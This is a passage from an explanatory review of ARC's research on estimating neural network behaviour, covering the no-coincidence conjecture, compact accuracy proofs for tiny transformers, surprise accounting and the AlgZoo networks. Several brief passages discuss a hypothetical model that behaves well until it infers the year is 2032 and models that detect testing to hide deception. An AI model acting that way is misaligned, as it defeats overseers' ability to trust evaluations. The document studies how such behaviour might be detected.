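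Winer also gives an example in which the rule works well. Each whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average value, a sampler might check 1,000 random numbers and divide the total by 1,000, with a typical error of about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the values behave like independent coin flips. It can check the same 1,000 numbers but divides the total by 2^30, so its estimate stays very close to zero. If the assumption is right, its typical error is about 0.00003. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, implies that the average shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin flips as the range grows.

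As this example shows, a mechanistic estimator may use random numbers to choose what to examine. But ARC's example of the three conditions breaks Winer's rule because it uses samples to estimate how often each condition holds. A fully mechanistic estimate would also need an explanation of each condition.

The rule is strict because of cases like Hilton's hypothetical model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Good behavior in tests is poor evidence about a model that may be able to detect when it is being tested. But a mechanistic estimator with an incomplete explanation can also be badly wrong about such a model, so anyone using the rule has to trust the explanation instead of the tests.

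### More sophisticated sampling

Importance sampling can find rare events with far fewer runs than simple Monte Carlo, so an estimator that only matches simple Monte Carlo might still be worse than methods already in use.

ARC replies that sophisticated samplers do better only by exploiting structure in the problem, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. A more formal argument starts by treating the sophisticated sampler, including its random numbers, as a new network whose output is the sampler's estimate. If the sampler is unbiased, the new network has the same average output as the original. Applied to the new network with ε equal to 1, the matching sampling principle implies that some mechanistic estimator takes about as long as one run of the sampler and has a mean squared error no larger than the sampler's variance. ARC acknowledges that the argument has a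 technical gap, because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture.

The argument shows that the principle, if true, covers nearly all sampling methods. Only a direct comparison can show whether any existing mechanistic estimator can beat a good importance sampler.

### Do explanations always exist?

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and said its plan combines two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely because people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result in mathematics and physics that they have studied closely.

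ARC has turned a version of this claim into a precise mathematical statement, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, then 2^20, or about a million, inputs end in ten zeros. In a random-looking circuit, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is about e^(−1024), or 10^−445. Some circuits have the property for a clear reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

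The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and an explanation and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, the program must accept some explanation of reasonable length (polynomial in the circuit's size). For 99% of random circuits, it must reject every explanation. If it had to do this for every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every 3-SAT formula without a solution would then have a short proof of that fact, which most computer scientists doubt. The 1% allowance makes the conjecture far more plausible but limits its use as a safety check, because the program could wrongly accept up to one random circuit in a hundred, far more than have the property.

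The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. The conjecture could still be false, and ARC wrote that it might then lose faith in the explainability of neural networks and change direction. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Refuting a stronger form would therefore be evidence against the weakened form, unless the extra assumption is false.

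Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for an equivalent statement about neural networks. They first need networks that behave like random functions, because otherwise a strange property might not be a coincidence. They find that, with a standard choice of scaling, wide random networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed numbers. The function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not, because its output is never negative. Their formula implies that, in a random ReLU network, the correlation between two unrelated inputs rises to 0.32 after one nonlinear layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and approaches 1 with more layers. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes it average zero, so it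 then meets the condition.

They then propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an output whose numbers are all negative. As printed, this property does not look rare. Each input has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an all-negative output, so on average one input will give one, and if outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks will have no such input. The checking program would have to accept all of these networks, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1% of all networks. The property would be as rare as intended if it concerned only half of the output numbers.

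Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They think ARC's original conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behavior leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they think circuits nobody can explain may be common and probably exist inside AI models. They have shown only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially with network size, whereas for random reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially. Even a proof would not show how much computation it takes to find an explanation.

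### Can anyone find them?

ARC's other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Training finds complicated behavior by making many small adjustments to the weights, and ARC hopes that a similar process can find the explanation. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds of being right. He draws some optimism from mathematics, where people have found and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. But they often took far longer to explain a pattern than to notice it, so this history supports the first bet better than the second.

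The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that once explanations can be checked formally, finding them becomes a search problem with a goal that is easy to evaluate. The search may still be hard, since solutions to 3-SAT are also easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

Cryptography suggests that the search will sometimes be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. A network scrambled this way could have a simple explanation, the original program, that nobody could recover from the weights. ARC's solution is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

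In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a constant multiple of T's time. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts. E can follow the whole training process, so it doesn't have to derive the explanation from the finished weights alone.

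ARC considers doubling the computation used for training acceptable to avoid a catastrophe, but that is a lot of computation to use just to make predictions more efficient. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, so if a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, finding its explanation would take as much computation as 30 trillion forward passes. Even if applying the explanation took no computation, it would have to replace 30 trillion single-token predictions to make up for this, or 3 billion estimates of averages for one-token outputs, each as accurate as 10,000 samples. If it were used to estimate the probabilities of one-in-a-billion events to within 10%, about 300 estimates would be enough.

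David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that some facts a model learns from real data have no deeper reason, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone tests it, it could overlook deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation should take as given, or how much of its limited capacity to give to each behavior.

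Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be more accurate than playing out games at predicting how much losing the queen lowers a chess-playing model's chance of beating a given opponent. The explanation would leave out unimportant random details, which the estimator would compute when time allowed, like the 1,024 combinations in the circuit example. Only facts about the outside world would remain as assumptions, and ARC would prefer the simplest assumptions that account for the data. This makes the plan easier to test but also more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges.

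ARC has little experience with the kind of structure that training produces. Winer wrote in mid-2026 that ARC had not yet fully understood a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

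## Formal proofs of accuracy for small trained transformers

The Alignment Research Center considers proofs unworkable for large networks, but it funded a detailed test of them on small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some tiny transformers do their task, then used that knowledge to prove lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy. Such a proof is compact if checking it takes less computation than running the network on every possible input.

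### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks receive K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments K is 4. Each network is a transformer, the design behind language models, with one layer, a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences. On average, the trained networks get 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

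They all work in much the same way. The head scores each number in the sequence, and the scores determine how much attention each one gets. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so in the sequence 17, 42, 8, 23 nearly all the attention goes to 42. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and deleting the part of the attention score that depends on position leaves the average accuracy at 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

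### A proof as a prediction

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument is short and only has to be written once, so nearly all of the proof's length is the record of running the program. Gross and colleagues therefore measure proof length in FLOPs.

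A proof is therefore a forecast that takes a known amount of work to check. It gives a minimum for how often the network will be right across all the sequences it covers, including ones nobody has run. The proof's length measures only the work of checking it, not the work of studying the network and finding the proof, which is F in the break-even formula. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other methods, since requiring a short proof favors simple explanations and requiring a tight bound favors accurate ones.

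A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than ablation. If an explanation implies that some part of the network is unimportant, ablation can replace that part's activity with its average, but a proof must account for the largest error the part could cause. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but have not done so.

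### From brute force to shorter proofs

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences and counts the correct answers. It requires no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.

The next proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of contributions from the numbers it reads. An average can't be more harmful than its most harmful component, so a sequence with two different distractors is no more likely to cause an error than one that repeats the more harmful of the two. To certify 17, 42, 8, 23, the proof checks sequences like 17, 42, 17, 23 and 8, 42, 8, 23. The last number stays fixed because the network produces its answer at that position. Each sequence to check then contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, each with a few possible numbers of copies. Gross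 and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. In a podcast interview, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said that the proof relies on only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

A proof that uses less than cubic compute can't check each distractor separately. If all the distractors are at least some minimum distance below the largest number, the sub-cubic proofs apply a worst-case bound to all of them at once. If any distractor is closer than that, the proofs count the network's answer as wrong, which happens for about 6.9% of sequences in the network that the researchers studied most closely.

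These proofs also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes k to the right answer and another contributes −k, where k depends on the largest number and ranges from 0 to 10. The two always cancel, but the worst case is 0 for the first part and −10 for the second. Adding these gives −10, even though no single sequence produces both. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of FLOPs.

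Other proofs replace a matrix with a simpler approximation and bound the error. They do this for the attention scores and for the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. Of the 102 proof strategies, 100 are sub-cubic variants. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with FLOPs rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
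|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Approximate attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Approximate attention scores and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Approximate attention scores, cheapest error bound | 2^21 | 31.6% |
| The same, with approximate direct path | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The brute-force figure looks too high. It works out to 8.4 million FLOPs per sequence, but adding up the network's matrix multiplications gives about 68,000 per sequence, or about 2^40 for all the sequences. By that count, the cubic proof takes as much arithmetic as about 500 forward passes and replaces 16.8 million.

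The last four proofs guarantee a lower accuracy than the sub-cubic one without using noticeably fewer FLOPs. They save work on the attention scores and the direct path, but every proof in the table still multiplies out the matrices that copy numbers to the output. The other savings will make little difference to the total until someone finds a way to avoid that step.

The advantage of a structural argument is much clearer for longer sequences. With K = 20 there are about 10^36 possible sequences, and Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2^148 FLOPs, or 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 94.1% for K = 5 and 91.4% for K = 10.

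The researchers interpreted one network in detail, then applied the same proof strategies to the other 150 and to 604 more with different input sizes. So in this case, retraining the network doesn't require a new explanation. Gross told Filan that brute force takes only a minute or so for K = 4, so the explanation was hardly worth finding for practical use at that size.

### Understanding, length and tightness

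The first of Gross and colleagues' two main conclusions is that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding. They measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values that must be looked up because the proof's explanation doesn't determine them. Brute force requires looking up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about 2^30 values. The cubic proof requires about 2^14, and the sub-cubic proofs require 2^12 or 2^13.

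Some of this relationship is built into the measure, because a proof that looks up more values takes longer to check. The step that nobody could shorten is better evidence. The researchers know that the head copies numbers to the output, but not how its matrices do this for 64 numbers with only 32 dimensions, and at this step they had to multiply everything out. Gross describes the same experience with later networks, where getting stuck on a proof usually revealed a gap in the explanation.

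The second conclusion is that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Several proofs approximate the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. That pattern is on average 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varies between networks. Where the ratio is higher, the approximation is more faithful and the guaranteed accuracy tends to be higher, even though the proof is the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, an increase in the ratio from 490 to 750 goes with a gain of about 5 percentage points in guaranteed accuracy. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound.

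Across all the proofs, the ones that use the most understanding have the loosest bounds, because they are also the shortest and shortening a proof usually means losing detail. A fair test of an explanation therefore has to compare bounds from proofs of similar length.

### Compounding structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. It arises, for example, in the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 table that is the product of four matrices. Calculating the table's main pattern takes little compute, but a proof also has to bound everything left over after removing that pattern and a few weaker ones.

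In the most closely studied network, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, before the network rescales the score. The leftover parts of the four matrices change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of that increase, so they rarely affect which number gets the higher score. But calculating this limit requires multiplying out the leftover parts, which is the work the proof is meant to avoid.

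The alternative is to bound each matrix separately and combine the bounds. One way is to find the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a list of numbers. For the four leftover matrices, these factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying them assumes the worst case, where every matrix receives its input in exactly the direction it stretches most. The product is about 30, which allows two scores to differ by 43. That is six steps, so the proof can no longer rule out that the head gives more attention to 36 than to 42.

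Bounds that take less computation are even looser. A method that reads each matrix only once gives a bound of 97, or 14 steps. Another, which uses the sum of the squares of each matrix's entries, gives 2,732, or about 390 steps, while the whole range from 0 to 63 has only 63 steps.

The real error is much smaller than the bound because most of it cancels. Each entry in the product of two matrices that share a dimension of 32 is a sum of 32 terms. The sum is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the size of one term if the signs are effectively random, but 32 times if they all agree. A bound based only on the sizes of the entries has to assume that the signs all agree, so it is too large by a factor of about 5.7. After three multiplications in a row the factor is about 180, and a deeper network would have many more multiplications.

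Treating the leftover entries as random numbers would not give a proof, and here it would also be slightly wrong. When Gross and colleagues replaced these entries with random ones from the same distribution, the largest difference averaged 1.31. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover entries have some structure. The researchers suspect that training allowed larger errors among the large numbers, because the largest number in a sequence tends to have a bigger lead when it is high.

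Switching from a partial multiplication of the leftover matrices to the bound that takes the least compute lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%, although the network and its explanation are unchanged. Gross has suggested fine-tuning networks to suppress the noise, which would make it easier to prove things about them. ARC instead gives up worst-case guarantees and estimates the likely effect of the noise.

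### Modular addition and group operations

The Max-of-K networks contain no MLPs, which make up most of a typical language model. Gross considers the nonlinear functions in MLPs the hardest part to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons. The network containing it adds two numbers and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had checked what the MLP does to those angles only by running it on every input.

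Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Students learn to estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and here each neuron supplies one rectangle. The curve's total area is given by

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\left(k(a+b-c)\right)$$

where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency and φ is an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The formula requires each neuron to use an angle in its output weights that is twice the angle in its input weights, and in the trained network this holds almost exactly. Yip and colleagues confirmed the overall picture in another 150 networks.

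They turn this into a guarantee by using the steepness of the curve and the widths of the rectangles to bound the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area. The computation grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, and it doesn't require running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. That saving is unimportant for such a small network, but the method would scale well, since reading every weight once is about the least work any complete check could do.

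The resulting bounds are "non-vacuous", meaning that the maximum error is smaller than the quantity the MLP is computing. That is a low standard, and Gross told Filan that the bounds are "kind of bad". He said this is because nobody knows why the network's particular angles approximate the integral so well. For one frequency, the gaps between neighboring angles average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as uneven as random placement. The errors from rectangles that are too large must largely cancel the errors from those that are too small, but without an explanation of this cancellation, the proof can't use it to tighten the bounds.

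In this work, Yip and colleagues discovered how the trained networks do well on pairs of inputs for which the algorithm described above gives a very weak signal. The networks compensate with a second set of frequencies, each twice one of the main ones. By contrast, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the Max-of-K proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, also used compact proofs, on networks trained to carry out group operations. Group operations include modular addition and the combining of rotations or rearrangements. A symmetry argument shows, with very little computation, that an idealized version of the network always gives the right answer. The rest of the proof bounds the difference between the idealized weights and the trained ones. According to Gross, this second part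 accounts for essentially all of the computation and takes about as much as several forward passes. It is tedious to write, but the same techniques worked for Max-of-K, modular addition and group operations, so researchers may not have to reinvent them for every network.

### Larger models

Nobody has produced a compact proof for a full language model. In early 2025 Gross was advising a project working toward one using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all of a model's layers at once. The proof would compute how well the model would perform if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then bound the error. It would run the model on the crosscoder's features instead of on every text, and check how much each pair of features interferes.

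The number of checks grows with the square of the number of features, so a crosscoder with a million features would need around a trillion forward passes. By comparison, 10,000 random runs are enough to estimate a failure rate to within half a percentage point. Gross did not know whether the method would take less computation than even brute force, and expected the bounds to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as data points. The project's more realistic goal was to use the size of the error terms to identify which features interact.

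Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) prove a narrower kind of statement in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*. Their algorithm can prove that a particular prompt fixes a model's output, whatever text follows it, up to a given length. They tested it on a one-layer transformer that includes an MLP and the other standard components. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token continuations, and one proof predicts the output for all of them. The computation grows only with the cube of the continuation's length. But the proof applies only when the model ignores the added text, and ignoring it is a failure in most uses.

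Work from 2026 mostly certifies explanations near a particular input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention, such as which tokens receive the most, that hold for all sufficiently small changes to the input. Ladner and Althoff verify a language model one layer at a time, starting each layer with activations from actual rewordings of a sentence. This keeps errors from compounding across layers, but the results do not combine into a proof about the whole model. They found that GPT-2's sparse autoencoders and similar replacements become less faithful in later layers. Loose bounds do not fully explain this, since the errors they found by searching for bad inputs also grew.

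Gross doubts that compact proofs will ever cover deployed models that were not trained to be interpretable, except for proofs that amount to running the model while skipping near-duplicate inputs. He is more hopeful about high-stakes uses where developers would be willing to change the model to fit a partial explanation.

Proving that a model is safe would also require a definition of "safe", and nobody has one as exact as Max-of-K's definition of a correct answer. Gross proposes using a second model as a rough judge of safety and proving that it would approve the first model's outputs on a very broad range of inputs. He doesn't think the judge has to be very trustworthy, because people could learn from a short enough proof why the outputs look safe and then decide whether the reason was good. Filan pointed out that the broader range makes the proof harder, and this seems like a serious problem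 given how quickly the bounds deteriorate even for networks with 8,300 weights.

### Proofs compared with sampling

Brute force is the right baseline for someone who needs certainty, but someone who only wants to know a network's average accuracy can test it on random inputs, which gives a better estimate than these proofs for the same amount of computation. The cubic proof takes about as much arithmetic as 500 forward passes. Running a typical Max-of-4 network on 500 random sequences would estimate its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.13 percentage points, whereas the proof's bound is 4.6 points too low. Moving to K = 20 doesn't help the proof, because sampling's accuracy doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

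The proofs instead offer certainty about particular inputs. The cubic proof shows that a typical network gets every one of about 16 million specific sequences right. This remains true if the mix of inputs changes or if an adversary picks the worst of those sequences. Sampling could establish this only by running the network on all of them. The proof is also useful for rare events, since the failure rate on the certified sequences is exactly zero.

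The proof leaves the other 4.7% of sequences, about 787,000, uncertified. The bound is loose, since the network fails on only about 13,000 of these, and the proof doesn't show which ones fail or whether any do. For a network this small, one could run it on all the uncertified sequences and get its exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the runs that brute force needs. But with K = 20, the uncertified 11.6% comes to more than 10^35 sequences, far too many to run.

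A loose bound can therefore make a good network look unacceptable. If a developer required proof of 99% accuracy before using a Max-of-4 network, a typical one would fail with the cubic proof, even though its true accuracy is 99.92%. A requirement that the network fail less than once in a million inputs would be much stricter. The proof would have to certify all but 16 of the 16.8 million sequences, so it could leave almost no noise unexplained.

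## Estimating the behavior of small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center tries to estimate the likely effect of a network's small errors instead of bounding the worst effect they could have. It describes a draft by Gabriel Wu that does this for a Max-of-K network. The draft roughly follows the cubic proof, but its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy.

An estimate can be close by luck, so ARC uses two tests to judge the explanation behind it. One compares the estimate's squared error with that of sampling using the same amount of compute. The other, surprise accounting, measures how coincidental the network's behavior still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

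### Surprise accounting

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. ARC scores an explanation by adding two amounts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first amount counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behavior remains once those facts are known. They resemble the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they can be added because both are measured in bits.

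ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines the inputs through a tree of seven gates, the bottom half combines the same inputs through another tree, and a final gate joins the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

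The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noticing this takes one bit and reduces the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to 0.415. Next, at each of the eight inputs, exactly one half of the circuit has a NOT, while at each of the seven later positions either both halves have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.1%. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Together, these patterns make the bottom half's output the opposite of the top half's, so the final OR always gives TRUE.

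| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third explanation contains 16 of the 23 bits of the complete one but scores only 0.08 bits better than the second. A researcher could find most of the full explanation and see almost no improvement in the score.

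The complete explanation also saves a lot of computation on larger circuits. For a circuit of the same design with 100 inputs, it would involve 299 facts about the gates, while testing every combination of inputs would take 2^100 runs.

### The criterion for full understanding

ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. Picking one option out of 2^k takes k bits of optimization. A random circuit of this shape has all the patterns above with probability 2^−23, so finding one by trial and error would take about 8 million attempts, which is 23 bits of optimization. The explanation's total surprise is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

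By the same rule, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorized unrelated facts if no other account of the network's behavior has a lower total surprise.

The criterion is hard to apply to trained networks because nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization training used. The size of the weights gives only a loose upper limit. For example, the limit for ten 32-bit weights is 320 bits. The criterion also doesn't account for how long an explanation takes to apply. ARC now focuses on matching the squared error of sampling, which it generally expects to be easier than full understanding and more useful for estimating rare events.

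### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks meant as test cases for understanding a network completely. It contains transformers and recurrent neural networks (RNNs) with between 8 and 1,408 weights. They perform four kinds of simple task, some involving medians or longest cycles. ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For example, the answer for 3, 9, 5, 1 is the third position.

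An RNN reads a sequence one number at a time and keeps a running list of d numbers, its hidden state h. The state starts at zero, and each new number x updates it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ah + xb)$$

Here the matrix A and the list b contain weights set by training.

After the network processes the last number, another matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights.

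| Weights | Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Far less compute |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network has to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its ReLUs divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network would make no errors if a₀ and a₁ were equal in the two wedges around the line x₀ = x₁. They differ by about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer is slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁. Random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of directions that fall between the two lines. This is about 1 in 13,000,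 very close to the measured rate.

This takes a few arithmetic operations. Guessing 100% would also come within 1 in 13,000 of the true accuracy, so predicting the error rate itself is more impressive. Estimating that rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs.

The explanation uses about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), compared a₀ with a₁ in four wedges (4 bits), and found them nearly equal in the other two (22 bits). ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits of optimization too, since the near-equality probably had to be learned. It is therefore "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding.

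Going through the wedges one at a time is practically brute force, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to cover many regions at once. It produced two estimates using different amounts of compute, and both roughly matched sampling. To check that this wasn't luck, it added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy copies. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smallest one.

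### The 432-weight network

The next network has 16 ReLUs that act at each of ten steps. Each can be on or off at each step, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, so ARC looked for meaningful features instead of analyzing each combination. It worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. A third compares the latest number with the largest so far. The remaining two make the same comparison with one recent number left out, which reveals the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest.

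ARC then used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons become more complicated.

ARC considers the explanation of those five neurons incomplete because it doesn't lead to an estimate of the network's accuracy, though many interpretability researchers would count it as a success. Someone who knew nothing about the weights might guess 10%, since there are ten positions. If they learned that some neurons track the largest number, they could raise their guess, but they couldn't work out that the accuracy is 95.3%.

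Sampling can easily estimate this network's accuracy without an explanation of how the network works. A forward pass takes about 5,800 FLOPs, so 10,000 runs take under 60 million FLOPs and give the accuracy with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC wants a method that would also work on larger networks and rarer events, and says that merely matching sampling here would be "a major research breakthrough". A valid solution must work on average over noisy copies or retrained versions of the network, because an estimate for a single network could be right by chance.

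Readers have since made some progress. One found a simple formula that accounts for 99% of the variance in the signals of four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another worked out which ReLUs stay on after a large input, which reduces the remaining steps to ordinary matrix multiplication. Neither has produced the estimate ARC asked for. A third claims to have computed the 95.3% exactly from the weights, but has kept the code private and reported no comparison of error against compute. After Christiano returned in August 2026, ARC still considered explaining the AlgZoo models a milestone it had yet to reach.

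### Turning a network into a polynomial

Some trained networks are much easier to handle. If an MLP has one hidden layer and its inputs follow a normal distribution, the total input y to each hidden neuron is also normally distributed, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ that depend only on the weights and the input distribution. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, give the neuron's average output:

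$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\Phi'(\mu/\sigma)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ′ is its derivative, the bell curve. Weighting these averages by the second-layer weights and adding them up gives the network's exact average output. For standard normal inputs, this takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass, and it works equally well for trained and random weights. It doesn't give a classifier's accuracy, because that depends on which output is largest for each input.

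Belrose and Rigg use similar integrals to find the polynomial that best imitates the whole network, meaning the one with the smallest mean squared error. The method is ordinary least-squares regression, but formulas replace the data. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best quadratic is about

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \approx 0.20 + 0.50\,y + 0.20\,y^2.$$

This quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the ReLU's output, while the best straight line explains 73%. Since y is a weighted sum of the network's inputs, adding up the quadratics for all the neurons gives a quadratic in those inputs.

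They tested the idea on an MLP with one hidden ReLU layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs on synthetic images drawn from a mixture of normal distributions matched to the ten digits. A quadratic fits a single ReLU about as well, so the result may reflect the ReLU's shape more than anything the network learned. Still, it shows that training did not make the outputs depend mainly on what a quadratic can't capture.

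Despite the paper's title, Belrose and Rigg used both formulas and training to produce the MNIST quadratics. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 products of pixel pairs (including squares), so solving the regression exactly would require a matrix with 95 billion entries. Instead, they computed a starting point for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is simple, and then improved it by training on samples. The result is not fully mechanistic by ARC's standard.

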